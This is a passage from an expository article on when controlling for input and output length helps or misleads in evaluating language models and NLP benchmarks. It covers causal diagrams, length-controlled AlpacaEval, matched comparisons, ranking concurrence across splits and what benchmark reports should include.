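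Regression also has trouble separating two properties that almost always rise together. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests language models on logical proofs in Prolog, a programming language based on rules and facts. In the original version, each prompt contained only what its proof required, so prompt length rose with proof depth (correlation 0.97). Length seemed to explain nearly everything in a regression, with a coefficient of −1.48, while the coefficient for depth was −0.15 and not statistically significant.

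In a new version, questions of different depths shared the same prompt, which reduced the correlation between length and depth to almost zero. The coefficients for the same four models were then −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both significant. Length had a clear effect even on questions that needed no deduction, where accuracy fell from 99% with a typical prompt of 133 tokens to 86% with one of about 2,600.

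## When does controlling for length mislead?

Controlling for length corrects an error only if length is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. If extra clauses make a sentence harder partly by making it longer, comparing sentences of equal length removes some of the difficulty that a test of complex sentences should measure.

### When length is part of the difficulty

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to classify the variables a researcher might control for. Two of these diagrams cover most of the disagreement about length.

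In the first diagram, length is a common cause. In a Likelihood Split, length affects both which sentences go into the test set and how many errors a model makes, so the test set can look hard even if unusual wording doesn't make sentences harder for the model. Researchers should control for length here to test whether a model does worse on unlikely sentences than on likely ones of the same length.

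In the second diagram, length is a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. An extra clause makes a sentence longer, and the added length leads to errors. Suppose the clause lowers accuracy by 12 points, 9 because of the added length and 3 because the model has to work out how the clauses fit together. A comparison at equal length finds only the 3 points. It correctly measures the clause's effect apart from length, but understates how much harder the clause makes the sentence overall. According to *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), researchers cannot decide what to control for until they have said which effect they want to measure and how they think the causes are connected.

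Controlling for length can mislead even if length has no effect on errors. Suppose that each clause adds five words and lowers accuracy by 10 points, and that each descriptive word lowers it by 1 point. If two sentences have the same length and one has an extra clause, that sentence must also have five fewer descriptive words. The comparison then shows a loss of 10 − 5 = 5 points, half the clause's true effect. Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for a variable that has two causes because holding it fixed creates a link between them.

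Both diagrams probably apply to Spider. Godbole and Jia's length control also made the evaluation questions grammatically simpler, so some of the difficulty it removed may have come from complex grammar, which a test of unusual language might reasonably include.

Researchers may exclude the effect of length on purpose, as long as they say so. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is an example. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and it tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator and estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

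The length correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With length controlled, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

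A developer could also exploit a length correction by cutting short a model's weak answers. The regression would then attribute their losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of the length term to make this harder.

Some of what a longer answer adds is useful. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a judge's preference into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that does, which is the amount of information. They found that length affects the judge's choice through the amount of information, so correcting for length may penalise an answer for being thorough.

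One compromise is to remove only the excess effect of length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase requests. Good requests often include supporting phrases, which add words, so longer requests should get somewhat higher ratings. The tutorial therefore tests whether length raises the models' ratings more than human ratings. In its simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.56 with the models' ratings. For every 9.5 extra words, the models' ratings rose by 0.23 points more than the human ones. Only this difference counts as bias, but measuring it requires human ratings.

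Another option is to add a measure that does not reward length. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers removed a pattern linked to empathy from the internal state of Gemma, Google's open model, which also changed the length of its answers. An AI judge then scored the answers lower for cognitive empathy, but adjusting for length and prompt removed most of that drop. On a separate classifier that does not favour long answers, the drop was 0.199 before the adjustment and 0.193 after it. The researchers therefore relied on the classifier, and they add that adjusting for length cannot rule out other effects of the intervention.

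### Too few examples of the same length

Comparing two groups at equal length requires that both have examples of that length and that those examples are similar in other ways. Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, describe a case in which matching on length made a misleading result worse.

Debnath and Choudhury trained a transformer to predict a robot's movements from sequences of steps such as approaching, grasping and lifting an object. They then tested it on sequences with familiar orders of steps and on sequences with new orders. Surprisingly, the error was lower on the new orders. One possible explanation was that the sequences with new orders were shorter and gave errors less chance to build up, so they compared the results by length. The table gives the mean squared error over five runs.

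| | Familiar orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, in steps | 3, 4 and 5 | 4 and 8 |
| Error, all sequences | 0.0612 | 0.0124 |
| Error, sequences of 4 steps | 0.1705 | 0.0118 |
| Number of sequences of 4 steps | 178 | 244 |

The two groups shared only one length, four steps. At that length, the error on familiar orders was 14 times the error on new ones, compared with about 5 times overall. A reader who trusted the matched comparison would have been even more convinced that the model did better on new orders.

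The real cause was the mix of tasks. The familiar sequences came from three templates, and the only one with four steps included rotating a tool, which none of the new sequences involved. Rotation is hard to predict because the tool's axis is chosen at random in each scene. In one breakdown, the average error was 0.1806 for sequences with a rotation and 0.0010 for those without.

That last figure suggests new orders were in fact harder for the model. Familiar sequences without a rotation had an error of about 0.001, roughly a twelfth of the error on the new sequences. Debnath and Choudhury recommend including a rotation task among the new sequences, so that both groups are equally difficult apart from the order of steps.

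Researchers who build a length-controlled split can also balance the types of task within each length, but those comparing existing groups of answers have less control over that balance.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a method for training medical language models, compares six fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Four of the fine-tuned models typically wrote answers 2.4 to 3.9 times as long as the original model's. Of 516 questions, only 6 to 50 per model had answers of similar length. For one of the four, Apertus-8B, the win rate was 75.3% on all questions and 59.5% on those with similar-length answers. Even with 50 questions, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much length contributed.

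Regression does not solve the problem, because when the lengths overlap little, its estimate depends mainly on the formula chosen. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that does not check for enough overlap. For example, one older version of GPT-4 wrote answers that averaged 1,140 in length, against 2,049 for the baseline. The correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. That increase is more trustworthy if many of its answers were about as long as the baseline's.

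### Lengths that still differ after matching

Two sets of examples can have the same average length but different spreads of length, and that difference can affect accuracy. Suppose every training question has 10 words, while half the test questions have 5 and the other half 15, so both sets average 10. If the model gets 90% of questions right when they have 10 words or fewer and 50% when they are longer, it scores 70% on the test, and the whole 20-point loss comes from length.

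Matching the full distribution of lengths avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the unit used to measure length. Godbole and Jia group questions by number of words, but a rare word often takes several tokens, so among ten-word questions, those with the lowest likelihood probably have more tokens than the rest. If so, the test questions are still longer inputs to the model, even though the word counts match.

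Matching on tokens as well would remove that difference, but it might also remove part of the effect of rare words, which may be hard partly because they break into several pieces. Token count would then be a mediator, and whether to match on it would again depend on the question. A study of whether people's unusual vocabulary causes problems should leave the extra tokens in, while a study of whether a model knows what rare words mean should match on token count.

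Matching inputs by length can also leave differences in the length of the answers, as on Spider. In COGS, it cannot separate length from depth of nesting. The remedy is to measure every length that might matter, including those the split does not control, and to report any differences that remain.

### Does a result on one dataset apply to another?

A length effect found on one dataset does not reliably predict the effect on another. The same control made Spider easier and SNLI harder, and the models that perform best also differ between length splits.

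Sun and colleagues measured this disagreement with concurrence, the correlation between the results of the same models on two splits. They used Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the splits rank the models:

τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that the splits agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on. The study covered six models and 18 splits of four datasets. The fourth dataset, GeoQuery, contains 880 questions about US geography. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the length split of each dataset. Neural-BTG is a model designed for compositional generalisation.

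| Model | COGS | GeoQuery | Spider | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 20.7% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 24.9% | 16.2% | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Transformer | 28.7% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| T5 | 37.9% | 41.1% | 35.4% | 14.1% |
| BART | 34.1% | 36.1% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Neural-BTG | 20.5% | 20.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

BART came second on COGS and GeoQuery but last on Spider. T5 was best on three datasets, while the simplest LSTM had the highest average on SCAN. On COGS and GeoQuery, 12 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order and 3 in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Sun and colleagues report 0.54 for this pair of splits, presumably because they also accounted for differences between training runs.

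That was the highest of the six values. The lowest was −0.09, between GeoQuery and SCAN, and the average was 0.16. When Sun and colleagues compared a split with itself across repeated training runs, the average concurrence was 0.76, so random variation in training explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Each value of τ is very uncertain because it is based on only six models. If two splits ranked six models independently and at random, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so even 0.54 could be due to chance. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Without the correction for spacing, T5 would have scored zero on the COGS length split instead of 37.9%, and dropped from first place to last.

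Some of the disagreement comes from comparing very different tasks. SCAN tests following movement commands, while the other three datasets test semantic parsing. Without SCAN, the average concurrence of the length splits rises to 0.34. Sun and colleagues also tested NACS, which reverses SCAN by asking for the command that matches a sequence of actions. The length splits of SCAN and NACS had a concurrence of 0.73, possibly because they are so hard that many of the same models fail on both.

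Sun and colleagues compared rankings on length splits but did not test length-controlled ones, so low concurrence is not an argument against controlling for length within a dataset. Their results do mean that researchers should measure the effect of length separately on each dataset rather than apply a correction from one benchmark to another.

### Long inputs are part of real use

People send long questions and documents to language models, so a model that fails on them is less reliable than a length-controlled score may suggest. Godbole and Jia designed Likelihood Splits on the principle that a reliable system must handle rare inputs after learning from common ones. They argue that no training set can cover every rare case, and that the usual ways of collecting data produce too many common ones. If rare inputs tend to be long in practice, controlling for length makes the test less realistic.

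A length-controlled score also cannot show how much worse a model may do on inputs longer than any in its training data. On Spider, T5-base did far worse on the length split than on the length-controlled Likelihood Splits.

An uncontrolled score is not a good estimate of reliability either. The share of long examples in an uncontrolled Likelihood Split depends on how GPT-2 ranks the dataset, and there is no reason to expect it to match the share that a particular group of users sends. A law firm that works with long contracts and a shop that answers one-line questions would need to weight the same results differently. It is best to publish accuracy at each length so that users can calculate the average for their own mix of lengths.

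### What should a benchmark report include?

A benchmark report should give scores with and without length control, the length distributions of the training and test sets, and accuracy at each length. It should cover the lengths of inputs and outputs and state the unit of length, naming the tokeniser if the unit is tokens. It should also say whether the researchers regard length as a confound or as part of the difficulty.

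The table shows part of such a report for an invented model. One test set is random and the other contains questions with rare words.

| Question length | Training questions | Random test questions | Random test accuracy | Rare-word test questions | Rare-word test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 words | 6,000 | 600 | 90% | 200 | 84% |
| 11–20 words | 3,500 | 350 | 80% | 500 | 72% |
| 21–30 words | 500 | 50 | 60% | 300 | 50% |
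| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 85.0% | 1,000 | 67.8% |

The raw gap between the two test sets is 17.2 points. If the rare-word test had the same mix of lengths as the random one, the model would score 78.1% on it, and the gap would be 6.9 points. If the random test instead had the rare-word test's mix, the model would score 76.0% on it, and the gap would be 8.2 points. The two controlled gaps differ because rare words lower accuracy more in longer questions, so anyone who reports only one controlled gap should say which mix of lengths they used.

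A user can also work out an expected score from the table. If 10% of the user's questions are short, 30% are medium and 60% are long, and they contain rare words like those in the test, the model should get about 60% of them right. That is 18 points below the score with the random test's mix of lengths.

The random test has only 50 long questions, so the 10-point difference between the two tests at that length has a standard error of about 7.5 points and could easily be chance. The training column also shows few long questions, which may be one reason the model does badly on them.

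When a study measures several effects, it should report the influence of length on each one, because an average can hide differences between them. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares fictional patient descriptions that language models wrote with and without a structured account of the patient's thinking. In a regression on 15,000 descriptions, adjusting for word count left 92.4% of the structured account's effect on one rated item, Strategies, and 93.7% on another, Appraisals. The effect on a third item, Threat, collapsed when the researchers compared descriptions of equal length.
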